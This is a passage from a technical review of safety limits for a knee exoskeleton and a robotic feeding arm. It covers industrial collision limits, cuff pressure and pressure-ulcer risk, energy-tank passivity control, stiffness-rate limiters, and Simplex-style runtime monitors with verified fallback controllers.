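| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.40 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, ISO method | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 0.70 m/s |
| Hand, clamped, no recoil | 140 N | Infinite | 0.23 m/s |
| Face, head free to recoil | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Face, head against a headrest | 65 N | Infinite | 0.11 m/s |
| Face, head against a headrest, limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues | 40 N | Infinite | 0.07 m/s |

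ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's mass as half the total moving mass plus the payload. The mass a person feels in a collision varies with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues point out that it can exceed the estimate, in which case the calculated speed is too high. Device B's 5 kg should therefore be the largest value for any pose the arm adopts near the user.

Engineers check the calculation by letting the robot strike an instrument. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to measure force and pressure in pinching, crushing and impact. DGUV's guidance calls for an instrument with a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body region and for at least 1,000 measurements per second. An instrument bolted to a bench cannot recoil, so it measures more force than the robot would exert on a free hand. For Device B, it would measure three times as much, about 860 N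 at 1.4 metres per second. ISO/PAS 5672 covers instruments with a movable measuring unit and includes a conversion for fixed ones, but it does not cover friction or shear, both of which matter under a strap.

### A spoon near the face

A feeding arm has to approach the face, where the industrial limits are strictest. They are 65 N and 110 N/cm², and the multiplier for transient contact is "none". Zanella and colleagues take this to mean that 65 N applies to both brief and clamped contact. DGUV also tells designers to lay out the workplace so that contact with the head is excluded, and to rule out contact with the eyes or larynx under all circumstances. A factory can usually follow that advice, but Device B has to come within millimetres of the mouth to do its job.

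For the face limit of 65 N, the formula gives a maximum speed of 0.16 metres per second if the user's head can move back and 0.11 if it rests against a headrest. The first worked example's speed of 0.25 metres per second would produce about 105 N on a free head and 153 N on a supported one. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the same speed, 250 mm per second, as the ceiling for an industrial robot's "reduced speed" function, so an integrator who relies on that setting would exceed the face limit.

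ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about whether a tap on a supported head counts as clamping. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner et al., 2022) identifies two sets of definitions in the specification. Under the first, whether contact is quasi-static or transient depends only on whether the body part can recoil. The second also requires quasi-static contact to last for an extended time. A quick tap from a spoon on a head that cannot move back is therefore quasi-static under the first set, but neither quasi-static nor transient under the second. For a user in a wheelchair with a headrest, the cautious choice is to assume clamping throughout.

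The 65 N limit looks high. In the statistical model of Behrens and colleagues, the median participant felt pain when a blunt surface pressed on the jaw muscle with about 24 N, and 65 N exceeds the pain threshold of roughly nine people in ten. Their proposed limit of 40 N lowers the permitted speed to 0.07 metres per second. This delays the user little if the arm slows down only for the last 10 cm, which then take about a second and a half.

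Pressure is a stricter constraint because a spoon has a thin rim. Suppose 0.2 cm² of the rim touches the skin. The ISO limit of 110 N/cm² then allows 22 N, and the 40 N/cm² that Behrens and colleagues propose for clamped contact allows only 8 N. At 8 N, the formula gives 13 mm per second, which is too slow for a comfortable meal. A flexible handle is a better remedy than slowing down further. If the handle bends 1 mm for each newton, the combined stiffness falls from 75 N/mm to just under 1 N/mm, and the permitted speed rises to about 110 mm per second. A soft rim would also help by spreading the force over more skin.

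Zanella and colleagues, however, suggest raising the force limit in proportion to the contact area, because they take the tabulated forces to assume an area of no more than 1 cm². The limits for the face do not fit that assumption, because the pressure limit of 110 N/cm² over 1 cm² would give 110 N, while the force limit is 65 N. DGUV treats the force limit as a separate protection for deeper tissue, so a padded gripper should still stay within it.

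All of these figures are also for the jaw muscle, the only point on the face that the researchers tested. Behrens and colleagues warn that a limit is valid only for the location where they measured it. No limits are listed for the lips, gums, teeth or palate, so the numbers for Device B are upper limits for the outside of the face and can't be used to judge safety inside the mouth.

### Why the limits do not carry over to users

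ISO 10218-2 does not cover medical use, aids for the physically impaired, lifting or transporting people, or any setting open to the public or to non-working adults (ISO, 2025). Other standards, including ISO 13482 for personal care robots, cover some of these uses. ISO/TS 15066 also applies only to industrial robots, though its principles can be useful elsewhere (ISO, 2016). There are stronger, biological reasons than these scope restrictions to be cautious about applying industrial limits to wearable and assistive robots.

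Behrens and colleagues recruited people between 16 and 67 and excluded anyone whose health might complicate the tests. Their limits assume a group that is 70% male, because men's and women's results differed at several points on the body. The study included nobody like the typical user of a feeding arm, who may be 80 years old with thin skin and fragile bones.

The formula can mislead when applied to children. If a child's head has an effective mass of 3 kg and the designer keeps the adult force limit of 65 N, the permitted speed for a free head rises from 0.16 to 0.17 metres per second. Because the lighter head recoils more easily, the formula allows a faster impact to a smaller and less developed skull. Correcting this requires force limits measured or derived for children.

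Pain thresholds are also a poor guide for skin with little or no feeling. *Understanding occipital pressure sores in UK military casualties* proposes pain as the sign that tissue is overloaded, but only for tissue with normal sensitivity, which many wearers with a spinal cord injury lack. People with chronic pain, by contrast, reach their pain limit at much lower pressures than others.

The largest gap concerns the duration of contact. ISO/TS 15066 treats contact shorter than half a second as transient and has no separate category for contact that lasts for hours. Zanella and colleagues conclude that existing standards barely cover sustained contact and do not address the strain and overuse injuries it can cause.

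### Forces that human carers use

Limits can also be set by measuring what skilled people do. Rafiq and colleagues used this method to set their dressing robot's force thresholds of 15 N and 35 N. An occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over each participant's left arm with a hand-held instrument that recorded force and torque. The 28 trials covered four patterns of spasticity and included planned disturbances to see how the therapist adapted.

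The industrial limit for a clamped forearm or wrist is 160 N, more than four times the therapist's forces. Most of the difference comes from their different purposes. The industrial limit is meant to keep an accident from causing injury, while the therapist's forces show what is normal in care, so anything well above them suggests that something has gone wrong. A limit based on normal care is more useful for an assistive robot because it can trip long before tissue is at risk.

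Measured forces still need interpretation. A therapist who pulls with 15 N also feels the fabric catch, watches the person's face and talks to them, and may ease off within a fraction of a second. A robot that pulls with the same force but senses less is more dangerous. Healthy volunteers can also relax an arm they are holding stiff, whereas someone with real spasticity cannot. Designers of Device B could use the same method by giving experienced carers a spoon with a force sensor in its handle.

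### Pressure under a cuff

Device A pushes on the leg through cuffs. If a cuff sits 0.20 metres from the knee, it must push with a force of 40 / 0.20 = 200 N to deliver the full 40 N m. Spread evenly over 100 cm², that force produces a pressure of 20 kilopascals (kPa), or about 150 mmHg. A poor fit that halves the contact area doubles the pressure to 40 kPa.

This pressure would pass the industrial limits, which allow 250 N/cm² (2,500 kPa) on the thigh. The cuff would apply less than 1% of that. The 200 N force is also below the thigh's 220 N limit for clamped contact, although it exceeds the 130 N limit for the lower leg.

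Research on cuffs gives very different results. *Soft robotic suits* (2021) cites a meta-analysis in which pressure around a limb became uncomfortable at roughly 16 to 34 kPa and painful at 20 to 27 kPa. Some people found it unbearable below 40 kPa. For people with chronic pain, the pain threshold was between 10 and 18 kPa. Device A's cuff pressure is therefore about at the pain threshold for a healthy wearer when the cuff fits well, and above it when the cuff fits badly.

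Real exoskeletons reach these pressures. *Design and Evaluation of Torque Compensation Controllers for a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2019) cites a thigh-strap pressure of up to 37 kPa in a person with a spinal cord injury walking in a powered device. The paper's own simulation produced pressures over 40 kPa, even with 200 cm² of strap.

A torque cap alone cannot keep the pressure within a limit, because the same torque can produce different pressures. Bessler and colleagues distinguish the pressure of a strap tightened around the limb from the local pressure where the robot pushes, and injuries usually develop where bone lies close to the skin. Posture also affects the pressure. In *Force Sensing for Wearable Human-Robot Interfaces via Fluidic Innervation* (2026), the pressure in a pad on the arm rose strongly as the elbow bent, while the weight in the hand had a less regular effect. The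 result needs confirmation in more people, but it is another reason to put sensors in the cuff. Such sensors are still uncommon, and according to *Integration of 3D Printed Flexible Pressure Sensors into Physical Interfaces*, their absence from padded braces makes it difficult to find any pattern in the skin injuries that exoskeleton studies report.

### Pressure and duration

Pressure ulcers develop when sustained load squeezes blood vessels shut, blocks the drainage of waste or deforms cells directly. Osuagwu, McCaughey and Purcell (2023) write in *A pressure monitoring approach for pressure ulcer prevention* that a lack of blood supply causes damage over hours, while direct deformation can kill cells within minutes. The people most likely to wear Device A are also the most vulnerable to pressure ulcers, whose incidence after spinal cord injury is between 25% and 66% according to *Clinical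 Presentation and Integrated Management of Pressure Injuries*.

Many pressure monitors simply flag anything above 32 mmHg, or about 4 kPa. Osuagwu and colleagues criticise such rules because they leave out duration. They use a curve that other researchers fitted to rat muscle:

damaging pressure after time t = K / (1 + e^(α(t − t₀))) + C

Here K is 23 kPa, C is 9 kPa, t₀ is the time at which the curve is halfway down, and α sets how steeply it falls. The damaging pressure is about 32 kPa for very short exposures. It falls with longer exposure and levels off at 9 kPa, below which muscle should survive indefinitely. Device A's 20 kPa is near the middle of the curve, where the outcome depends almost entirely on how long the pressure lasts. The 40 kPa under a poorly fitted cuff is above the curve for any duration.

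This curve is unsuitable as a clinical limit because it describes steady pressure on rat muscle, whereas an exoskeleton applies changing pressure to human skin. If the curve applied directly to a strap, 37 kPa would injure the wearer almost at once, but the 2019 exoskeleton paper warns of ulcers only after prolonged use. *Ambient Pressure Changes as an Unrecognized Risk Factor for Pressure Ulcer Development* applies the same curve to wheelchair users but treats its results only as indicative. Newer laboratory work does not remove the uncertainty. In *An ex vivo animal model*, muscle samples taken from animals also followed a falling curve, but with a zone in which cells might live or die. One sample survived 90 minutes at 21.1 kPa when the curve predicted damage. The study excluded this sample as an outlier, although it had only one sample for each combination of load and time.

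Walking makes the estimate harder because the pressure falls whenever the motor relaxes. Osuagwu and colleagues propose a running score that rises under load, decays during relief and triggers an alarm at a set level. The score depends heavily on how quickly tissue is assumed to recover. One earlier study assumed one second, while a clinical guideline for spinal cord injury recommends two minutes of relief, based on the time oxygen takes to return to the tissue. If Device A unloads its cuff for 0.4 seconds in each stride, that is 40% of the recovery time assumed in the study but only 1/300 of the relief recommended in the guideline. Until someone measures recovery under exoskeleton cuffs, the cautious assumption is that tissue barely recovers during the brief unloading in each stride.

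Designers can avoid part of the problem by aiming for the lower end of the curve. Keeping a 100 cm² cuff under 9 kPa would limit its force to 90 N and the torque to 18 N m, too little for a wearer who needs 40 N m. A cuff of about 220 cm² could deliver the full 40 N m at the same pressure, and moving it to 0.30 metres from the knee reduces the area needed to about 150 cm². These areas assume that the pressure is evenly distributed and the strap adds none, so a real cuff needs to be larger. The envelope should monitor the measured pressure, prompt the wearer to take a break when the running score gets too high, and never release a loaded knee to relieve the skin.

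### Angle, speed and torque

Joint limits depend on the wearer's measured range of motion and how quickly the motor can stop the joint. As the earlier braking example showed, a knee can be within its angle limit but moving too fast to stop before reaching it. A better limit sets a maximum speed for each distance from the end of the range. If Device A brakes with all 40 N m, it decelerates at 80 radians per second squared, so the highest speed from which it can stop within 10 degrees (0.175 radians) is √(2 × 80 × 0.175), or 5.3 radians per second.

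That figure is too optimistic because it leaves out the guarantee's conditions. The angle sensor may be wrong by one degree, which leaves nine. The wearer's muscles may oppose the brake with 10 N m, which cuts the braking from 80 to 60 radians per second squared. During the five milliseconds before the brake takes hold, the policy may still be driving the leg forward with full torque, adding half a radian per second. With all three included, but not the weight of the leg, the limit falls by a third, to about 3.6 radians per second.

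A wearer with spasticity may need a much lower speed limit. A clinician would have to move the leg faster and faster to find the speed that triggers the stretch reflex, and the device would have to stay below that speed even if this made walking slow.

Torque limits are usually set below what the motor can deliver. In *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks*, Zhang, Divekar and colleagues (2026) fitted eight older adults with a hip exoskeleton whose motors can produce 25 N m. They capped the torque at 22 N m for safety and to prevent overheating, and raised the assistance gradually during a practice session. Their controller, which uses virtual springs instead of a neural network, reduces hip-extension torque when the wearer goes down stairs, because too much could bring the foot down early. All participants wore a harness to protect against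 falls, so the study provides little evidence about whether the cap would prevent them.

A cap of this kind should apply only to the policy, so that the fallback controller can use the motor's full torque. Suppose Device A's designers capped the policy at 35 N m, the same proportion of the maximum as in the hip exoskeleton. If that cap also applied to emergency braking, the leg would travel farther before stopping, and the speed limit calculated above would no longer be valid.

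The rate at which torque changes also needs a limit, to give the monitor more time to detect a wrong command. Without one, a wrong command can take Device A from zero to 40 N m within a single policy period. After 50 milliseconds, an unresisted leg would be moving at 4 radians per second and would have turned nearly six degrees. If torque can rise by only 200 N m per second, the leg would reach 0.5 radians per second in the same time and turn half a degree.

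But the same rate limit would be dangerous in a knee that is giving way, because full torque would take 200 milliseconds to arrive and a freely falling body drops 10 cm in about 140. The fallback controller therefore has to bypass the rate limit as well as the cap. For the policy, the rate limit should apply to both increases and decreases in torque while the foot carries weight, because a sudden loss of support can be as harmful as a sudden push. Even with all these limits in force, a knee moving at 3.6 radians per second under 35 N m receives about 126 watts from the motor, so the envelope also has to control the energy the device delivers.

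## Limiting power and energy during contact

At 126 watts, Device A's motor delivers 12.6 joules in a tenth of a second, about four times the kinetic energy of the unloaded leg at its speed limit. If the leg does not speed up, the wearer's muscles, tendons and joint have to absorb the energy. A torque cap cannot prevent this, because it limits how hard the motor pushes at each instant but not how far the leg moves during the push.

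### How a capped controller adds energy

One cause is delay, which can make the device add energy to the leg's motion. Suppose Device A holds the knee near a set angle with a stiffness of 100 N m per radian, and its torque arrives 10 milliseconds late. The torque is then too weak as the leg swings away from the set angle and too strong as it swings back. This acts as negative damping roughly equal to the stiffness times the delay, which here is 1 N m per rad/s. If nothing else damps the motion, each cycle lasts 0.44 seconds and is about 50% larger than the last. An oscillation that starts at 3 degrees and 5 N m reaches the 40 N m cap in about two seconds. The leg then has 8 J of energy, although no command has exceeded the cap.

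Changing the stiffness can also add energy. A virtual spring with stiffness K and displacement x stores ½Kx² of energy. At 0.2 radians, raising K from 50 to 150 N m per radian increases the torque from 10 to 30 N m and the stored energy from 1 to 3 J. The motor supplies the extra 2 J. A policy adds energy twice per cycle if it stiffens the spring at the end of each swing and softens it as the leg passes the middle, where the spring stores no energy.

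*Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) lists changing impedance, contacts that switch on and off, and obstacles that block a planned motion as sources of unwanted energy. Blocked motion is a particular concern for Device B. If the user bites the spoon as it enters the mouth and the planned path continues for another 4 cm, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre pushes with 40 N. That force is within the industrial face limit of 65 N, but the arm's virtual spring also stores 0.8 J. When the user lets go, that energy can drive the 5 kg arm inward at nearly 0.6 metres per second, more than three times the permitted speed for a free head.

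### Passivity and the energy tank

Passivity is the formal condition that rules out this kind of energy gain. Let V be the energy stored in the robot and its controller, F the force the person applies to the robot, and v the velocity at the point of contact. The robot is passive if, for every possible motion and every time t,

V(t) − V(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ F · v ds

The right-hand side is the net energy the person has put into the robot. Because V cannot be negative, the robot cannot give out more energy than it received plus what it stored at the start. A physical spring with a damper always meets this condition, but a battery-powered motor may not.

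The condition applies to the running total, so a passive robot may still give out energy at some moments. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) points out that a robot that has already dissipated enough energy can be allowed some active behaviour later. An energy tank keeps track of this in software. The controller subtracts energy from the tank when it does work and, in most designs, adds the energy lost to damping. The same paper explains that the tank needs an upper limit because a long quiet period could otherwise build up enough energy in it to allow behaviour that is unstable in practice, even though the robot remains passive in theory.

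The tank's starting balance matters just as much. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) defines the task energy as the smallest balance with which the robot can complete a task passively. Any larger balance also satisfies the definition of passivity, so a designer can make almost any controller passive by giving it a big enough tank. According to the paper, a tank sized this way provides no safety guarantee.

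It is hard to choose how much energy the tank should hold for Device A. The motor can deliver up to 63 J while the knee straightens through 90 degrees as the wearer stands up, but just 3.2 J brings the unloaded leg to its speed limit. A tank large enough for standing up therefore holds about 20 times the energy needed to bring an unloaded leg to that limit. The energy budget should depend on whether the foot carries weight, and a separate power cap should limit how quickly the controller can use the energy.

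### Four cycles of a tank

Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, place a tank with a power cap between a learned policy and a robot arm. Every 10 milliseconds, the algorithm performs four steps:

1. Multiply the commanded force by the measured velocity and take the absolute value. This is the power, p.
2. Set the scaling factor γ to the smallest of 1, P_max / p and E / (p × Δt), where P_max is the power cap, E the energy in the tank and Δt the length of the cycle.
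3. Multiply the command by γ and send it to the robot.
4. Subtract γ × p × Δt from E, keeping E between zero and the tank's capacity.

The paper gives no values for the power cap or the capacity. The example below assumes a cap of 50 W and a starting balance of 1.2 J for Device A, whose unloaded leg is already moving at 2 rad/s.

| Cycle | Speed (rad/s) | Requested torque | Requested power | γ | Applied torque | Energy left |
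|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 N m | 40 W | 1 | 20 N m | 0.8 J |
| 2 | 2.4 | 30 N m | 72 W | 0.69, from the power cap | 21 N m | 0.3 J |
| 3 | 2.8 | 30 N m | 84 W | 0.36, from the tank | 11 N m | 0 J |
| 4 | 3.0 | 30 N m | 91 W | 0, tank empty | 0 N m | 0 J |

The algorithm counts 1.2 J of work, but the leg gains about 1.3 J because the calculation uses the leg's speed at the start of each cycle, and the leg speeds up during the cycle. Running the tank in Device A's 1,000 Hz torque loop would shrink this error about tenfold.

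A bigger problem is that an empty tank cuts off the torque that supports the knee. Because the algorithm uses absolute power, both braking and driving drain the tank, and it never refills. Once E reaches zero, γ is zero even if the knee is still, when holding it up requires torque but no mechanical work. On Device A, this would drop the wearer, just as a power cut would. Using signed power would stop braking from draining the tank, but the fallback controller that supports the knee still has to bypass the tank, as it does the policy's torque cap and rate limit.

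### The cost to a learned policy

Huang and colleagues tested their tank on a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm, which pushed small boxes and slid a tool through a one-metre maze by touch. In the real maze, a policy that planned whole trajectories succeeded in 89% of attempts, against 60% for a policy that chose a new velocity at every step. Both policies used the tank, so the difference supports planning whole trajectories but isn't evidence for the tank. They report that frequent tank interventions made the robot's motion hesitant under the step-by-step policy. Measured power exceeded the cap 2.3% of the time with the trajectory-planning policy and 3.1% with the step-by-step policy, probably because the algorithm limits power calculated from the commanded force, while the measurement used the force at the wrist.

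*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the energy limits better. Its policy also moved a Panda arm through a maze by touch, choosing the next movement and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N per metre. One version was trained with only a 40 N force limit. For the others, a training episode also ended if the policy used up an energy budget or, in some versions, drew energy too quickly.

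The force-only policy succeeded every time when tested in simulation under the limits it had trained with. Success was 99.3% with an energy budget of 8 J and 91.3% with 4 J. Adding a 0.7 W power limit to the 8 J budget lowered success to 62%, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points between training runs. At least at these settings, limiting power reduced success much more than limiting total energy did.

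The researchers then gave all the policies the same 6 J energy budget and 0.5 W power limit. Without a filter enforcing these limits, the force-only policy repeatedly exceeded the power limit. With the filter, it completed the maze reliably, as did the policies trained with budgets alone. This comparison favours the filter, because breaking an energy limit counted as a failure and the filter makes that impossible. Even with the filter on, the policy trained with an 8 J budget exceeded the 40 N force limit twice. On the real arm, the force-only policy failed one of its three trials after pressing too hard at a turn. The other policies passed all of theirs, but three trials per policy are too few to establish a difference.

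The two groups also disagree about whether to use these safeguards during training. Huang and colleagues keep the tank active while the policy learns, whereas Zhang and colleagues add their filter only at deployment, arguing that it would otherwise correct mistakes before the policy could learn from them. Neither study compares the two methods on the same task.

When the tank is empty, Zhang and colleagues' filter instead stops the stiffness from rising any further, which leaves an ordinary spring and damper. That would be much safer for Device A than zero torque.

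*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) applies a similar idea to a vision-language-action model that proposes stiffness, damping and virtual mass for a robot arm. The controller draws energy from the tank only when stiffness or virtual mass increases. For stiffness, it draws ½ × (increase in K) × x̄², where x̄ is the largest displacement the designer expects. If the tank holds less than that, the controller makes only part of the change. In the earlier example, raising Device A's stiffness from 50 to 150 N m per radian at 0.2 radians requires 2 J, or 2.4 J with the paper's safety factor of 1.2. With that factor and only 1.5 J available, the stiffness rises to about 113 N m per radian.

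Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial proposals and found no violations of their passivity condition when the shield's projection step was on. Without that step, 50.5% of the proposals violated it. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, the full system had no passivity violations, but 4.7% of attempts failed the safety criterion, which also limits force and torque. A plain energy tank failed that criterion in only 0.5% of attempts but completed fewer insertions (26.0% against 31.8%). On a real arm, the full system inserted 27 of 30 connectors and the plain tank 18 of 30, and no trial reached the force thresholds. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passivity limits energy exchange, not peak force, so their system has a separate force monitor.

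### Limiting how fast stiffness rises

A simpler option is to let the network choose the stiffness but limit how quickly it can increase. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, do this for an elbow exoskeleton. Their network receives a written description of the task and the recent motion of the joint, and predicts a target angle and a stiffness K. It learned from simulations of nine movements at three levels of assistance and three body masses. The controller then makes the joint behave according to

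M ë + D ė + K e = external torque

where e is the target angle minus the actual angle, each dot denotes a rate of change, and M and D are a chosen inertia and damping.

The stability argument uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the error and its rate of change are both zero and positive otherwise. If it can never increase, the error cannot grow without limit. Ma and colleagues choose

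V = ½M(ė + γe)² + ½(K + γD − γ²M)e²

where γ is a positive constant. Differentiating V and substituting the equation of motion, with the external torque set to zero, gives

dV/dt = (γM − D)ė² + (½ dK/dt − γK)e²

Neither term can be positive if γ ≤ D/M and dK/dt ≤ 2γK. The largest allowed γ is D/M, which gives the rule that the limiter enforces:

dK/dt ≤ 2(D/M)K

Stiffness may fall as quickly as the network likes, because softening a spring removes energy.

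The proof assumes that the external torque is zero, which leaves out the wearer, whose arm is strapped to the device and constantly pushes on it. It also assumes that the controller cancels the exoskeleton's own dynamics exactly. Choosing γ = D/M leaves no margin, because the first term disappears and, if K rises at the maximum rate, so does the second. V then stays constant, so this argument no longer proves that the system settles.

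The limit is also loose. Ma and colleagues do not give their values of M and D, but if M is 0.1 kg m² and D is 2 N m per radian per second, the limit lets stiffness grow by a factor of e^(40t), doubling every 17 milliseconds. If something holds the elbow 0.1 radians from its target and stiffness starts at 50 N m per radian, the torque can rise from 5 to 40 N m in 52 milliseconds, an average of about 670 N m per second. This is more than three times the rate limit suggested for Device A's policy.

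The mathematics allows high torque even without a wearer. With γ = D/M, V is at least ½Ke², so the error is at most √(2V/K) and the spring torque is at most √(2VK). Raising K lowers the bound on the error but raises the bound on the torque. An envelope that uses this rule therefore also needs caps on K and on the torque itself.

The experiments measured tracking and effort, and did not compare the exoskeleton with the limiter on and off. The average tracking error across the nine movements was 0.1 radians. In a ten-minute lifting task with a 10 kg load, apparently with one participant, energy use was 10.9% lower with the new controller than without the exoskeleton, and 8.0% lower with an existing method for generating the target motion and stiffness. But the participant moved 67 boxes without the exoskeleton, 64 with the new controller and 62 with the existing method, so the savings per box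 were only about 7% with the new controller and less than 1% with the existing method.

### When the wearer has to refill the tank

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, described a tank-based controller for a wearable arm that can apply more than 48 N m of torque. A reinforcement-learning policy drives simulated arm muscles, and their torques become the reference for the exoskeleton. An optimiser smooths spikes and reduces assistance when a second network detects an unusual interaction.

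The controller has two energy tanks, one for the work it does in following the torque reference and one for energy introduced by its estimate of the joint's motion. As a tank approaches its lower limit, the controller gradually reduces the corresponding action to zero. In a simulation with periodic torque commands, the version without tanks released net energy into its surroundings in every cycle. The version with tanks stayed passive but followed the torque command less accurately.

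In one test on the real device, the tank for the elbow started nearly empty, and the exoskeleton compensated only for its own dynamics and friction. Assistance began about 14 seconds in, when the wearer pushed the joint in the direction it was turning, which refilled the tank. Chen and colleagues list this dependence on the wearer as a limitation and suggest looking for a way to guarantee a minimum level of help. With assistance, activity in the participants' main working muscles fell by up to 64% in static tasks and 48% in a movement involving several joints. All five participants were able-bodied, however. People with healthy muscles can refill a tank easily, but someone who needs the device because of weakness may not be able to.

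The proof that the exoskeleton and wearer settle down together also assumes that the wearer is passive, although the exoskeleton's own passivity does not depend on this assumption. Muscle can do work, and a spasm can do a lot of it suddenly. In this design, a spasm that pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving could refill the tank, which is another reason to keep the tank's capacity small.

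### Does 0.30 joules guarantee 50 newtons?

Energy limits can also apply before contact begins. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm to take small objects from a person's palm. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the object pushed with more than 50 N in 52% of attempts. Adding a reward for gentle contact reduced this to 13%, and further rewards for smooth motion and a slower final approach reduced it to 0.2%. The final policy completed 87% of simulated handovers, compared with 33% and 56% for two established methods of learning under constraints.

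Mulkana and colleagues added a shield to the real robot, using a control barrier function that stays positive while kinetic energy is below 0.30 J. With an assumed effective mass of 0.93 kg, this limits speed to 0.80 metres per second. The shield slows any faster command without changing its direction. They conclude that this guarantees a contact force below 50 N, because force depends on how quickly momentum changes.

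But how quickly momentum changes depends on the stiffness of the contact, which they do not specify. In the spring model used for the collision limits, tissue that absorbs energy E reaches a peak force of

F = √(2Ek)

An energy of 0.30 J produces no more than 50 N only if the stiffness k is below 50² / (2 × 0.30), or about 4,200 N per metre. The industrial value for a hand is 75,000 N per metre. At that stiffness, the formula gives 212 N for a hand that cannot move. A free hand of 0.6 kg recoils and absorbs only 0.12 J, which still produces 133 N. Keeping the force on a trapped hand below 50 N would require limiting the energy to 0.017 J and the speed to about 0.19 metres per second.

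In 360 real handovers with 12 people, the highest measured force was below 10 N, and 95% of the trials stayed below 7 N. This is good evidence that the robot was gentle in those trials, but it does not test the shield's limit, because in the same model 10 N on a free hand corresponds to an impact at only about 0.06 metres per second, far slower than the shield allows. The sensor also took only 250 readings per second, while DGUV's guidance specifies at least 1,000. An impact on a free hand would last about 7 milliseconds, so the sensor might record one or two readings and miss the peak.

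The energy limit also depends on the assumed mass. If the arm's effective mass in some pose were 3 kg instead of 0.93 kg, it would carry 0.97 J at the same maximum speed. For Device B, the 65 N face limit allows only 0.028 J when the head rests against a support. Copying the 0.30 J limit to Device B would let its 5 kg arm move at 0.35 metres per second, with a calculated force of 212 N on the face.

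### Which harms need which limit

Power is force multiplied by speed, so a power limit gives no protection when nothing moves. A robot can crush a trapped finger while delivering almost no power. A force limit does not limit energy, since a small force can deliver a lot of energy if it acts over a long distance or in time with an oscillation.

| Harm | Force or torque limit | Energy or power limit |
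|---|---|---|
| Crushing a trapped body part | Essential | Little use once motion stops |
| Skin damage under a cuff | Essential, with a limit on duration | Little use |
| Growing oscillation | Not enough, because each push can be small | Essential |
| Free leg driven towards the end of its range | Slows the build-up of speed | Limits the speed it can reach |
| Moving arm strikes the face | Sets the acceptable peak and limits pressing afterwards | Limits the energy before impact |
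| User releases a bitten spoon | Limits the push during the bite | Limits the energy stored for the release |
| Spasm | Limits the load on the stiffening muscle | Limits the work done on it, alongside a speed limit |

An energy limit can restrict force more tightly than the force limit does. For Device B to release no more than 0.028 J after a bite, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre may push with only about 7.5 N, far less than the 65 N allowed for contact with the face. The planned path also has to stop within 7.5 mm of where the teeth caught the spoon.

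Upper limits on force, power or energy cannot keep a knee from giving way, because that hazard comes from too little torque. Device A therefore needs a guaranteed minimum of support while the foot carries weight.

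## Building the monitor and the verified fallback controller

To guarantee that support, Device A needs a second controller that can hold the knee when the policy fails to, and a way to switch to it in time. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which combines the untrusted policy with a simpler fallback controller, verified in advance, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for systems with learned components.

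### The recoverable set

The monitor has to switch while the fallback controller can still succeed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the states in which it can. Let s be the state of the device, which for Device A's knee is its angle and speed. Let f(s, a) be the state one time step after command a, and β(s) the command that the fallback controller gives in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

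1. No state in R is unsafe.
2. If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The monitor must hand control to the fallback controller whenever the policy's command a would take the device out of R, that is, whenever f(s, a) is not in R.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves by induction that this is enough. Suppose the device is in R now. If the policy keeps control, the monitor has already checked that the next state is in R. If the fallback controller takes over, condition 2 ensures that the next state is in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the device never reaches an unsafe state.

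A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe can fail, as in the earlier example of the car near the wall. Miller and colleagues add that looking a few steps further ahead does not solve the problem, because a failure can become unavoidable before it is close enough for the monitor to detect. Such monitors also failed to prevent safety violations in some of the team's vehicle and aircraft simulations.

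### When Device A has to switch

Suppose Device A's leg is straightening at 4 radians per second and the fallback controller brakes with all 40 N m, which slows the leg at 80 radians per second squared. Sensing and computing take up to 5 milliseconds, and the motor takes another 5 to deliver its braking torque. If the leg keeps its speed for those 10 milliseconds, it travels

4 × 0.010 + 4² / (2 × 80) = 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees

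before it stops. The monitor therefore has to trip while the knee is still 8 degrees short of its limit. For any speed ω, delay T and braking deceleration a, it trips when

distance to the limit ≤ ωT + ω² / (2a)

At 2 radians per second the trip point is 2.6 degrees from the limit, and at 6 it is more than 16.

If the wearer's muscles push against the brake with 10 N m throughout, the leg speeds up to 4.2 radians per second during the delay and then slows at only 60 radians per second squared. With the trip point still at 8 degrees, the knee is moving at 2.4 radians per second when it reaches its limit. The policy can make things worse by driving the leg forward with full torque until the brake engages. The table gives the stopping distance from 4 radians per second in each case.

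| Wearer's push against the brake | Policy gives no torque during the delay | Policy gives 40 N m during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0° | 10.8° |
| 10 N m | 10.8° | 14.5° |
| 20 N m | 16.3° | 22.0° |
| 30 N m | 32.8° | 44.5° |
| 40 N m | Does not stop | Does not stop |

The monitor cannot predict the policy's next action, so it has to use the right-hand column. With the 10 N m allowance from the example guarantee and one degree for sensor error, Device A trips 15.5 degrees before the limit. If the wearer can push with 40 N m, the motor cannot stop a moving leg, and only a stronger brake or the mechanical stop protects the knee.

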